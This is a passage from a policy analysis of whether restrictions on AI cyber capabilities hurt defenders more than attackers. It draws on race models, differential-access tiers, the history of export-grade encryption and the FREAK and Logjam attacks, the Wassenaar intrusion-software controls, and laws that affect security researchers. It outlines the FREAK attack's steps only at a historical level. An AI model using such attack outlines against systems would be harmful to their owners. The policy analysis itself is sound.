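| *a* = 0.1, *d* = 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | About 27% |
| *a* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | About 14% |

Each fraction depends on how much a side used the restricted model and how much it loses by switching. If attackers did a fifth of their work with the model, and switching halves their speed on that work, then *a* is 0.1. If defenders did four fifths of their work with it and slow down by the same amount, *d* is 0.4. Defenders can lose four times as much as attackers because they used the model more, even when both find equally good substitutes.

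As open-weight models catch up, *a* falls towards zero, while *d* falls more slowly for defenders who can't run such models themselves.

### When patching is the slow part

Fixing a flaw takes at least two steps, and a rule may slow only one of them. Suppose defenders need 5 days to find a flaw and 25 to deploy the fix, or 30 days in all. If a rule slows discovery by 40%, finding the flaw takes 8.3 days and the whole process takes 33.3, so the fixing rate falls by only 10%. If the rule slows deployment by 40% instead, the process takes nearly 47 days and the rate falls by 36%.

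The simple formula is only approximate when the defender has to finish two steps before the attacker finds the flaw. Cosandal and colleagues give the exact formula for this case. If the attacker needs a month on average, slowing defenders' discovery by 40% leaves them worse off unless attackers slow down by at least 13%. That threshold is slightly higher than the 10% from the rough calculation, but still far below 40%.

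Patch deployment is slow. In Lohn and Jackson's data, about 80% of flaws had a patch by the day of disclosure, yet after 100 days only about half of machines had the patches for half of the flaws. They estimate that removing all delay in writing patches would lower the peak share of exposed machines by about 13%, while making deployment five times as fast would lower it by about 25%.

They also considered flaws for which defenders have no head start, and supposed that tools could write both exploits and patches instantly. After 100 days, 30% more machines would be exposed than without the tools, because attackers can use an exploit at once while defenders still have to install the patch. On those assumptions, defenders would gain from a rule that kept both tools from everyone. That argument was stronger in 2022, when such a rule might have kept exploit-writing AI from attackers, than it is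 now, because attackers can download capable models.

Finding more flaws can even make things worse. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated a network of 260 systems and found that once usable discoveries arrive faster than staff can fix them, unfixed flaws pile up and the risk of a spreading break-in rises. With discovery at eight times its normal rate, doubling repair capacity left about 0.33 unfixed flaws per system, while dividing up the network without adding capacity left 0.88. Restricting a model that only finds flaws would do little harm to an organisation with a long backlog.

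All this assumes that defenders find flaws quickly, but old flaws such as Copy Fail went unfound for a long time. If finding a flaw takes 300 days and deploying the fix takes 25, slowing discovery by 40% cuts the overall rate of finding and fixing flaws by about 38%, nearly the full 40%. Cosandal and colleagues likewise treat discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. In one of their models, the number of attackers working on an unpatched flaw grows over time, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if both discovery and spare patching capacity outpace that growth. In their numerical example, they sped up attack and defence by the same factor, and discovery fell behind.

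Rules and safeguards could also slow patching. Administrators delay patches partly because a bad one can break their systems, and Lohn and Jackson suggest that better testing would let them install patches sooner. Exploits like Theori's help to test patches, so a safeguard that blocks them may hurt defenders more when they test patches than when they look for vulnerabilities.

### Attackers who can give up, and repairs after a break-in

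In the simple race attackers try equally hard whatever happens. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let them choose. Their subject is flaws in AI systems, but the mathematics would apply to other software. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after a break-in, and the attacker then decides whether searching is worth the cost. When the attacker does search, the chance of a break-in is

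1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*),

where *m* is the defender's discovery rate, *μ* is the repair rate after a break-in, and *θ* rises with the value of a break-in and with the attacker's productivity. If *mμ* is at least as large as *θ*, the attacker gives up.

A rule that makes attackers 20% less productive lowers *θ* by 20%. If it also slows the defender's discovery by 20%, the two effects cancel, as they do in the simple race. But if it slows repair by 20% as well, *mμ* falls by 36%, and attackers would have to become 36% less productive to offset this. If a defender's chance of a break-in starts at 20%, a rule that made attackers 30% less productive and slowed both discovery and repair by 20% would raise that chance to about 23%.

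Refusals to help with incident response, like the one Hugging Face encountered, therefore hurt defenders more than the simple race model suggests. They slow repair, which gives the intruder more time inside the system, and that extra time also makes the next attack more worthwhile.

### What the race leaves out

Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw a defender has found. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the best study they knew of supported his argument but did not settle the question. If Rescorla is right, much of defenders' searching for flaws prevents few attacks. It may even cause some, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed. A restriction on finding flaws would then hurt defenders less than the race implies.

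AI probably weakens that argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people working separately do, and they show that this overlap favours the defender. If attackers and defenders run similar models, a flaw that a defender finds is more likely to be one that an attacker would later target.

The simple race also treats all defenders as one group. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that hospitals and public utilities already struggle to install patches because doing so disrupts their work. Suppose a rule slows attackers by 30%, doesn't affect half of the defenders, and slows the other half by 40%. In the simple race, the share of flaws exploited before they are patched falls from 20% to about 15% for the unaffected defenders and rises to about 23% for the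 rest. The average is just under 19%, so a government could report an improvement even though half of the defenders were worse off.

Many attacks don't require a new software flaw. Withers reports that experts generally saw social engineering, or tricking people into letting an attacker in, as the area where AI had helped attackers most by 2025. Lohn and Jackson model a phishing campaign in which an attacker emails an organisation's staff and needs one person to click before anyone raises the alarm. If 3% of recipients click, as with ordinary phishing emails, the attacker does best by sending 26 emails, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI raises the click rate to 30%, the attacker needs only 9 emails and the chance rises to 84%. Detectors that catch a quarter of the emails bring the chance back down to 28%. Limits on exploit-writing would not stop such a campaign, but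 a broad suspension could deprive defenders of a model they were using to detect it.

### Differential access

If the result depends on the gap between the two sides' losses, a rule can be designed to widen that gap in the defenders' favour. The 2025 proposal for differential access describes how an AI developer might do this. The developer first rates a model's cyber skills from 0 to 6, where 3 corresponds to an experienced practitioner and 6 to a well-resourced state. It then rates possible users by how securely they could handle the model and by how much other people depend on them. The developer uses both ratings to help decide how freely to share the model.

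For riskier models, managed access might have three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, large security vendors, major software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors, start-ups, security researchers | Help with exploits that prove a flaw, but not with a detailed attack on a named target |
| 3 | Everyone else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use requests |

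The proposal gives several reasons for deliberately favouring defenders. Developers often decide who gets access to a model by considering how people could misuse it, without asking which defenders could use it safely. Adversaries who can't get a restricted model may turn to open ones, steal the restricted one or build their own. Many defenders also lack the money and expertise to adopt AI even when access is unrestricted, so one scheme offers start-ups early access and financial incentives to build protection for critical infrastructure.

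The simple race illustrates how serious the proposal's "offensive overhang" could be if defenders were shut out. An attacker who becomes four times as fast while defenders get no faster wins 50% of the time instead of 20%. If both become four times as fast, the attacker still wins 20% of the time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares the same two cases in a fuller model, also with a factor of four, and finds that the expected number of open flaws is substantially higher when only attackers use AI.

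Differential access also has problems. Developers are supposed to rate a model by its highest score in any area, so a model that is excellent at writing exploits but mediocre at everything else counts as dangerous in every area. The proposal would let developers switch off particular abilities to make a model safer to share. But Withers notes that aggressively suppressing one ability often damages related ones, and defenders in the third tier would get the weakened model.

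Early access also works best if the strongest models find every flaw that weaker ones can, because vetted defenders could then fix those flaws before attackers with open-weight models discover them. Withers treats it as an open empirical question whether the strongest models do find them all. Less skilled human researchers sometimes find flaws that better ones miss, and if models do the same, attackers with weaker models would still find some flaws first.

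Small organisations are the hardest to serve. The proposal acknowledges that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and it addresses this mainly by favouring those whose work protects others. A small clinic may not need the model if its software supplier has it, but the supplier can't correct the clinic's configuration errors or install patches for it.

### How much attackers would have to lose

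The models disagree about the fourth premise, and the disagreement is large. Suppose a rule makes defenders 20% worse at whatever it affects. They come out behind unless attackers lose at least this much:

| Model | What the rule does to defenders | Loss attackers must suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple race | Slows the whole process by 20% | 20% |
| Two-step race, 5 days to find and 25 to deploy | Slows finding by 20% | About 6% |
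| Majumdar and Chavan | Slows discovery and later repair by 20% each | 36% |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe, each side finding 2 flaws in 10 | Cuts defenders' finds by 20% | About 5% |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe, each side finding 8 flaws in 10 | Cuts defenders' finds by 20% | About 44% |

The fourth premise therefore does not always hold, even for capabilities that serve both sides equally. It is most plausible for a blanket suspension, which takes away help with testing, monitoring and incident response as well as with finding flaws. It is least plausible when a restriction limits only flaw-finding and the organisations affected already know of more flaws than they can fix.

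Saxe's claim about substitutes matters more than any of these differences. If attackers rely on open-weight models and lose nothing, the restriction hurts defenders more than attackers in every row of the table. If attackers lose even 10%, the result depends on which row best describes the defenders.

Vetting defenders reduces how much a rule must slow attackers to break even. In the simple race, a rule that slows every defender by 40% must also slow attackers by 40%. If half of the defenders pass vetting and keep their full speed, the rule must slow attackers by only about 24%. A critic of managed access would then have to show either that the rule slows attackers by less than that, or that attackers are most likely to target the defenders who fail vetting.

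## Historical cases: export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Hardly anyone has measured how much limits on AI slow attackers and defenders, but two older rules provide some evidence. In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption its companies could sell abroad, and in 2013 some forty countries agreed to control the tools behind commercial spyware. Governments aimed both rules at hostile users abroad, but the rules also affected people protecting their own systems. The harm to these defenders is much better documented for encryption than for spyware tools.

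### How weak encryption got into the web

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in an ordinary key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a machine testing a billion a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key.

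In the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption only if it used short keys. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes the US controls as a balance between foreign policy and trade policy. Firms could sell their software worldwide, and American intelligence could still read what foreigners encrypted with it. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), only the National Security Agency (NSA) was meant to be able to break export-size keys.

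The export limits were in force when encryption was first introduced to the web. Netscape released SSL, the first widely used protocol for secure web connections, in 1995, and its successor TLS became a standard in 1999. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser sends a list of the cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods) it supports and the server picks one. Exported browsers could offer only weak suites, but servers had to work with both exported and domestic browsers, so the protocols' designers put strong suites and deliberately weakened ones on the same list. The weakened suites exchanged keys using numbers of at most 512 bits. Numbers of this size give less protection than their length suggests, because the two methods involved, RSA and Diffie-Hellman, can be attacked with mathematical shortcuts that are far quicker than trying every key.

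The United States relaxed its limits on encryption exports in 2000, when the European Union also abolished its controls on trade between members. By then, open-source software and a lawsuit by the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein had made the US limits hard to sustain. The next version of TLS dropped the export suites, but software libraries kept the code for them and many servers still accepted them. An administrator who removed an old suite risked cutting off customers with old browsers for no visible benefit. In *Coming of Age*, Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018) found that browsers, too, had been slow to drop old algorithms in web traffic since 2012, though they adopted new ones quickly.

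### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used the leftover suites to break connections between up-to-date browsers and servers. The attacker has to be able to intercept the victim's traffic. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe the steps:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary, strong RSA encryption.
2. The attacker alters the request so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
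3. The server sends back a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its genuine certificate.
4. The browser ought to reject a key of a kind it did not request, but a bug makes it accept this one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which reveals the private key, and can then read and change everything that passes.

Factoring a key took hours on rented cloud computers, which is too slow for a live connection. But many servers reused the same temporary key for days, so an attacker could break it once and use it on every visitor. Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome had the bug. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers spent about $100 to crack an export-grade key on the NSA's own website. They could then insert content into the site, but this gave them no access to the agency's network.

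Logjam followed in May 2015 and did the same to Diffie-Hellman. The flaw was in the protocol, so the attack needed no browser bug. The server signs the numbers it sends but not the name of the cipher suite they belong to, so a browser cannot tell export-grade numbers from ordinary ones. Adrian and colleagues found that two 512-bit primes accounted for 92% of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. The more common prime was hard-coded in many versions of the Apache web server. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break a connection in a median of 70 seconds. At that rate, an attacker who had done the week of computing for one prime could break a thousand connections that used it in about 19 more hours.

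Estimates of how many servers were vulnerable depend on which servers one counts. Beurdouche and colleagues report that more than 25% of all HTTPS servers (those offering encrypted web connections) still supported export-grade RSA. Among servers whose certificates browsers trust, the figure was up to 37% in 2015, according to InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, the abstract of a 2016 conference talk by David Adrian. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, slides by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, gives lower figures for the most popular sites.

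| Share open to attack | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Popular sites, 2015 | About 10% | 8.4% |
| Browser-trusted servers, 2015 | Up to 37% | 3.4% |
| Browser-trusted servers, 2016 | 2% | 1% |

A third attack, DROWN, came within a year of FREAK, as Threatpost noted. It could break modern connections to servers that still accepted the 1995 version of SSL. According to Heninger's slides, 25% of popular sites were vulnerable in March 2016. Adrian's abstract gives a figure of 16% of browser-trusted servers later that year.

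These figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited. The papers describe demonstrations by researchers, but no case of a criminal or spy caught using FREAK or Logjam. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK was unsuited to ordinary criminals, who rarely control a victim's network connection, but very useful to intelligence agencies. Attacks by these agencies are also the least likely to become public, so the lack of known victims is only moderate evidence that there were few.

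An Australian election probably came closest to serious harm. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes an online voting site that relied on an outside server vulnerable to FREAK. A network attacker could have used that server to compromise votes. FREAK had become public less than two weeks before the election began.

### How much of the harm came from the rule

Without the export limits, nobody would have had a reason to design 512-bit suites, and neither attack would have existed. Adrian blamed the regulations outright in the slides for the 2016 talk, which had the alternative title "Top 10 Ways Bill Clinton Broke TLS!" But the attacks also depended on servers keeping the old suites and on a bug in the browser (for FREAK) or a gap in the protocol (for Logjam). Fixing any one of these would have stopped the attack, so the harm cannot be divided among the causes by percentage.

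Export suites had been part of web encryption for about twenty years when the FREAK attack appeared, but the rule had required them for only the first five. After the attack was publicized, the share of trusted servers open to it fell from as much as 37% to 2% in little more than a year. Removing the suites was evidently easy, and operators could have done it at any time after 2000, so most of the exposure in 2015 was due to slow removal. The rule did most of its damage before 2000, when many foreign users had nothing better than the weakened encryption.

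This offers lawmakers limited comfort, because slow removal is predictable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) scanned a million popular sites and found that 74,585 explicitly refused TLS 1.3, which was published in 2018. By March 2026, nearly half of the sites in its main sample defaulted to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but about 94% of those had got it through a hosting or delivery company such as Cloudflare. Among sites that appeared to manage their own encryption, fewer than 10% had it. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) examined 3,603 server configurations that list their ciphers explicitly and found that 37.6% still included a weak one, a category that covers more than export suites. It attributes this to administrators copying old instructions.

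Weak options seem to last longest where each owner has to remove them separately. The developer of a hosted AI model, by contrast, can lift a restriction for every user on the same day. Open weights are closer to the export ciphers, because if a rule led a developer to weaken a model's security skills before publishing it, every downloaded copy would stay weak after the rule ended.

A larger difference between the two cases is that the export limits weakened encryption, which is itself a protection. A limit on exploit-writing withholds a tool from defenders but does not weaken the protections they already have. So the encryption case is strong evidence against rules that require weak security, but only indirect evidence that defenders lose more than attackers when a rule restricts a dual-use capability.

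The NSA's loss of its advantage is more directly relevant. The policy depended on only the NSA being able to break the exported keys, but by 2015 anyone with $100 could. A rule that reserves a capability for the state works only while that capability stays expensive, and computing has become cheaper since then.

### What the 2013 controls covered

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement on which weapons and dual-use goods its members will subject to export controls. Each member writes its own rules and issues its own licences, and none can veto another's exports. In December 2013, the members added entries on "intrusion software" to the control list. Human rights groups had pressed for this after repeated cases of repressive governments using commercial surveillance technology.

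Under the definition, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it runs someone else's instructions.

The members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled two things connected with it:

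- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- technology for developing intrusion software, where "technology" is the export lawyer's term for technical information and assistance.

Anderson, in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, illustrates this with the catalogue of FinFisher, a company that sold spyware to governments. FinSpy, the program that runs on a victim's phone or computer, is intrusion software and needs no licence. The console an official uses to operate it does need one, as does FinFly ISP, a device installed at an internet provider to insert the spyware into files as people download them.

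This roundabout design was apparently meant to protect defensive work. If the list had covered malware itself, an antivirus company might have needed a licence to send a sample to a colleague abroad. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues share that concern but argue that the design did not resolve it (*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, 2014).

### How the wording reached defenders

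Much of the trouble came from the entry on technology for developing intrusion software. A useful report of a flaw explains how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation can count as such technology. Because the list exempted information in the public domain, a researcher could publish the explanation without a licence but might need one to send it privately to a software maker in another country.

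Careful researchers report a flaw privately before they publish it. Theori, for instance, told the Linux developers about Copy Fail weeks before publishing it. On a broad reading of the 2013 text, the private report might have needed a licence, while the publication would not have.

Incident responders had a similar problem. They could exchange malware samples, but Bratus and colleagues point out that responders also need to share explanations and tools that automate the analysis. They usually need to do this quickly. The first real public exploit for React2Shell appeared about 30 hours after the patch, and few licensing offices could process an application in that time.

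The entry on tools caused difficulties of its own, because so much defensive software handles malware. Bratus (2015), in a formal comment on the American version of the controls, gave several examples:

- Analysts run captured malware in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can watch what it does. A sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software.
- Cisco had released a tool that recovered files locked by the TeslaCrypt ransomware. It worked by defeating protections and extracting the decryption key, so the tool itself met the definition, and software specially designed to deliver it would need a licence.
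- Security courses and competitions use deliberately vulnerable programs, and students' solutions are intrusion software in the technical sense.

The definition was also too narrow in places. Ruohonen and Kimppa observe that attackers can exploit many flaws without making a program run externally supplied instructions. The US Commerce Department said technology for malware designed only to damage or destroy systems would fall outside its rule. On Bratus's reading, the controls could therefore restrict the delivery of a ransomware rescue tool but not technical help with a program that wiped a hospital's disks.

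### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules to put the controls into US law. Its draft expressly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. It also said that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Under a policy of presumptive denial, the bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day exploit or rootkit capabilities. (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine.)

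The bureau tried to calm critics by publishing answers to common questions. It said that exploit samples, proofs of concept, and information on how to find a flaw or what had caused it would not need a licence. Information on turning a flaw into an exploit that could reliably defeat modern protections would need one.

Bratus replied that this was the information software makers most needed. They give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit despite the protections already in place. Some of the research also had to stay private. Bratus's group at Dartmouth College had studied devices for electricity grids that it could see only under a non-disclosure agreement. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and US law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export", even inside the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models sorted people by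 nationality in a similar way.

Google called the draft dangerously broad and vague. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had fought the encryption limits, also objected, and security companies including Synack and FireEye formed a coalition against it. Memories of the 1990s probably made the reaction stronger. Bratus and colleagues recalled that the FBI had investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, the department withdrew the draft before the end of July.

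The refused licences and interrupted research described in these comments are therefore predictions about a rule that never took effect. The predictions are credible because Bratus was describing the daily work of a real laboratory. But people who comment on a draft rule have a strong incentive to describe its worst reading, and the bureau had already rejected parts of that reading.

### The case that the controls were narrow

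Anderson, writing for Access Now, another digital-rights group, reached the opposite conclusion about the Wassenaar text, arguing that the controls were "narrowly-tailored" to products with no purpose except surveillance. The phrase "specially designed" excludes software that merely could be put to a controlled use. A general exemption also covers software that anyone can buy or download and install without much help from the seller, including Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing framework.

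The spyware market fits this description fairly well. BlackShades, a consumer spying program, cost $40 for unlimited use. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device and sold only to governments. One contract for its equipment in Oman included 45 paid days of network analysis, installation and training. A licensing office could fairly easily tell such a product from a security scanner.

Anderson and Bratus's group disagreed about whether BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, was intrusion software. Bratus and colleagues thought it fitted the definition because it installed itself by changing the operating system's normal course of execution. Anderson listed it as falling outside the definition. Since even specialists could not agree about a firewall, an independent researcher without a lawyer had good reason to be cautious.

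Anderson largely conceded this, writing that unclear wording "has already threatened to impose a chilling effect" and that a reading which included standalone exploits would stifle research. The paper urged governments to avoid that reading, but the American draft then came close to adopting it. Anderson was probably right about what the members had wanted to control, but a licensing agency could read the wording more broadly, as the critics had warned.

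The exemption for generally available software may burden sellers who try to prevent misuse. Anderson notes that some sellers of testing tools restrict them to security professionals for this reason. These sellers may lose the exemption because their products are no longer available to everyone. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for publicly accessible information raises the same problem. An export rule with such an exemption would burden AI developers that vet their users, but not those that publish their models' weights.

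The 2013 amendments also included a more tightly drafted control on network surveillance systems. A system needed a licence only if it worked on a network of national scale, analysed and indexed the content of messages, and mapped the relationships between people. This wording spared defenders, and Ruohonen and Kimppa trace the dispute to the intrusion entries rather than to this one. But Anderson points out that the narrow wording also left out much of the equipment that governments use for censorship, because ordinary network operators use the same equipment.

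### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 rule

After the draft failed, American negotiators reopened talks with the other members. Ruohonen and Kimppa date the renegotiation to the December 2016 meeting, and the members adopted the main changes a year later. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The members also changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which largely resolved the complaint about sandboxes.

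The United States wanted to delete the concept of intrusion software but did not succeed. Ruohonen and Kimppa call the exemptions "a line in the sand", since the same exploit may be exempt in one setting and controlled in another. That is true, but the inconsistency may be unavoidable with a dual-use technology. The exemptions depend on who receives the information, which an exporter can check more easily than anyone can check a motive. They still do not help a company that sells testing tools privately.

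The United States finally issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule contains a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which removes the need for a licence in most cases:

| Recipient or use | Licence under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|
| Private company in most countries | Not needed |
| Government body in a country of concern, such as China or Russia | Needed, with few exceptions |
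| Private company in China or Russia | Needed, except for banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies, or for vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | Needed |
| Any use on a system without its owner's permission, if the exporter knows or has reason to know of it | Needed |

The last row depends on the owner's permission, as section 4 of Executive Order 14409 does. Bratus and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2014 to replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", programs designed to send data out of a computer without informed permission. This would have exempted finding flaws and writing exploits, and applied the control to a step that ordinary research does not need.

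The rule also fits poorly with the claim that restrictions leave capability with states. It is stricter towards foreign governments than towards private customers, and it favours hospitals and banks even in China and Russia. But the United States took eight years and a failed draft to produce it. An AI rule that took as long would arrive after several generations of models.

### Recorded effects

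A few companies did change their practices. VUPEN, a French firm that found and sold exploits, announced that it would restrict its business to approved government agencies in approved countries. It gave the Wassenaar changes as the reason, according to the security consultant James Gannon. This is the clearest recorded case of the concentration that critics of AI rules fear, because the firm kept its exploits and governments kept their access, while any company that might have bought the research to protect itself was shut out. Defenders may not have lost much, since a firm that sells exploits to governments has little reason to get the flaws fixed. In 2015 VUPEN's founder started a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, where the controls did not yet apply.

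In the other well-known case, Hewlett-Packard withdrew in September 2015 from sponsoring Mobile Pwn2Own, a competition in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate attacks on phones and the organisers pass the flaws on to the manufacturers. The company cited the difficulty of handling exploits under Japan's version of the controls. This was a loss to defenders, since the contest's purpose was to get flaws fixed, but it was temporary. The contest returned to Tokyo the following year with a new sponsor, before the members had agreed the exemption for vulnerability disclosure. The controls evidently made the event more expensive and legally riskier, but not impossible.

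There is some evidence that the controls also affected their intended targets. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside Europe. But China and Israel were not members of the arrangement, and Ruohonen and Kimppa doubt that it could stop intrusion tools from spreading. The controls slowed some governments that bought from European suppliers but barely affected other attackers, including criminals, who do not apply for licences. Even a small loss to defenders would therefore have outweighed the benefit against ordinary criminals.

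Nobody seems to have measured that loss. Gannon predicted that the controls would push researchers towards the black market, and quoted Katie Moussouris of the bug-reporting company HackerOne, who expected them to hinder the sharing of important research. Neither said how much research had stopped. Licence statistics could help if they showed how many applications came from researchers, how long those applications took and how many failed. Neither the critics of 2014 and 2015 nor Ruohonen and Kimppa, who published in 2019, give such figures.

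Comparing Europe with the United States would have been a good way to test whether the intrusion controls discouraged researchers from disclosing flaws. The EU applied the controls from the end of 2014, and the United States did not until 2022. Throughout those years, researchers in both places were reporting flaws to many of the same software makers. If the controls discouraged disclosure, the European share of reports should have fallen after 2014 and recovered somewhat after the exemptions of 2017. There was plenty of data, since HackerOne alone had helped to fix more than 8,800 flaws by mid-2015. The comparison would have had to account for the rapid growth of paid reporting programmes and for the fact that researchers also worried about criminal and copyright law. Software makers would probably have noticed a collapse in European reporting without any study, but they could easily have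 missed a fall of 10% or 20%.

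## Surveys and case records: legal risk and security research

Besides export licences, security researchers have to consider computer crime and copyright laws, which use the same wording for attackers and defenders. Several surveys since 2016 have asked researchers how they deal with the legal risk. Many fear legal action and some have abandoned work because of it, but nobody knows how many flaws stayed unfixed as a result.

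### What the laws forbid

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The offence depends on whether the owner gave permission, so the Act was no obstacle to work like Theori's on Copy Fail, which a researcher can do on a private machine. But someone who probes a hospital's live website without asking first could face charges or a lawsuit.

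Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and it can apply even to a researcher's own equipment. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues explain that lawmakers meant it to protect media publishers, but that companies can also use it against people who bypass software protections in a product they are auditing.

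Sections 202a and 202b of Germany's criminal code forbid gaining access to protected data and intercepting data. Section 202c, added in 2007, makes it a crime to prepare either offence, for example by writing or obtaining a program for that purpose. The German informatics society, Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), has criticised this ban on hacking tools from the start and objects that the three sections apply whatever the motive of the person who finds a flaw. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that section 202c does not cover dual-use tools, but the society's lobbying entry *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2026) still complains that researchers have to prove their work is legitimate. Regulators require car makers to secure their vehicles, yet *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests*, from the German car industry association VDA, warns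 that the necessary penetration tests carry criminal risks.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers tools. It is an offence to make or supply a program intending that someone will use it for computer crime, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to. The second part is a problem for defenders, because anyone who publishes a working exploit for a serious flaw, as Theori did, can guess that some attackers will copy it. A court would have to decide whether such a guess counts as belief.

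### Prosecutions and private threats

The best-known convictions of well-meaning researchers in Germany and Britain were for unauthorised access, not for the offences on tools. A German court convicted a programmer under section 202a in the Modern Solution case, according to heise online's *CCC*, an article on a hacker club's response to the planned reform. The programmer had reported that a company's software exposed its customers' data. A British court fined the security consultant Daniel Cuthbert in 2005 for probing a charity's donation page that looked fraudulent.

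Threats from companies are much more common than prosecutions. Of the 110 vulnerability researchers who answered Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' survey, 24 had received a legal threat over their work and two had been defendants in court. In the most famous DMCA case, around 2000, a Princeton group withdrew an accepted paper under legal threat.

The fullest account of such cases is Park and Thomas's *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026). They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents. They also interviewed eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. More than one participant had gone to prison on a conviction that a court later overturned, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers.

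*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that participants named contract law as a risk far more often than any anti-hacking statute. Many products have terms of service that forbid testing them or publishing the results. A company can cite these terms in a threatening letter at little cost. Some companies drop the matter as soon as the researcher's lawyer replies, but a researcher without a lawyer may give in.

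### Exemptions and reforms up to 2026

The DMCA lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years, and by 2017 a limited one covered security research. In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. The following year, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* notes that the department had long followed this policy informally. Putting it in writing therefore probably did more to inform researchers than to change how prosecutors acted.

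Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told SC Media that the policy did not go nearly far enough. The word "solely" leaves it unclear whether the policy covers researchers who also want pay or recognition. A later administration can withdraw the policy, courts need not follow it, and companies can still sue researchers.

Germany's justice ministry, BMJ (2024), drafted a bill to separate security research from punishable conduct. The bill would have made access lawful for someone who intended to find a flaw and report it to the manufacturer, the operator or another responsible body, such as the federal security agency BSI. Kipker, in *The new cybercriminal law*, points out that the draft did not change section 202c. The draft might still have helped people who write tools, because section 202c punishes only preparation for offences that the draft would have narrowed. The Bundestag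 never passed the bill. The present coalition has promised legal certainty for researchers, and in August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik was still calling for the change.

Portugal has gone further with Decree-Law 125/2025, which exempts good-faith work that helps to identify vulnerabilities. It took effect on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists the conditions, which include respecting data-protection law and not acting for economic advantage. The ban on acting for economic advantage may exclude some people who look for flaws in the hope of a reward.

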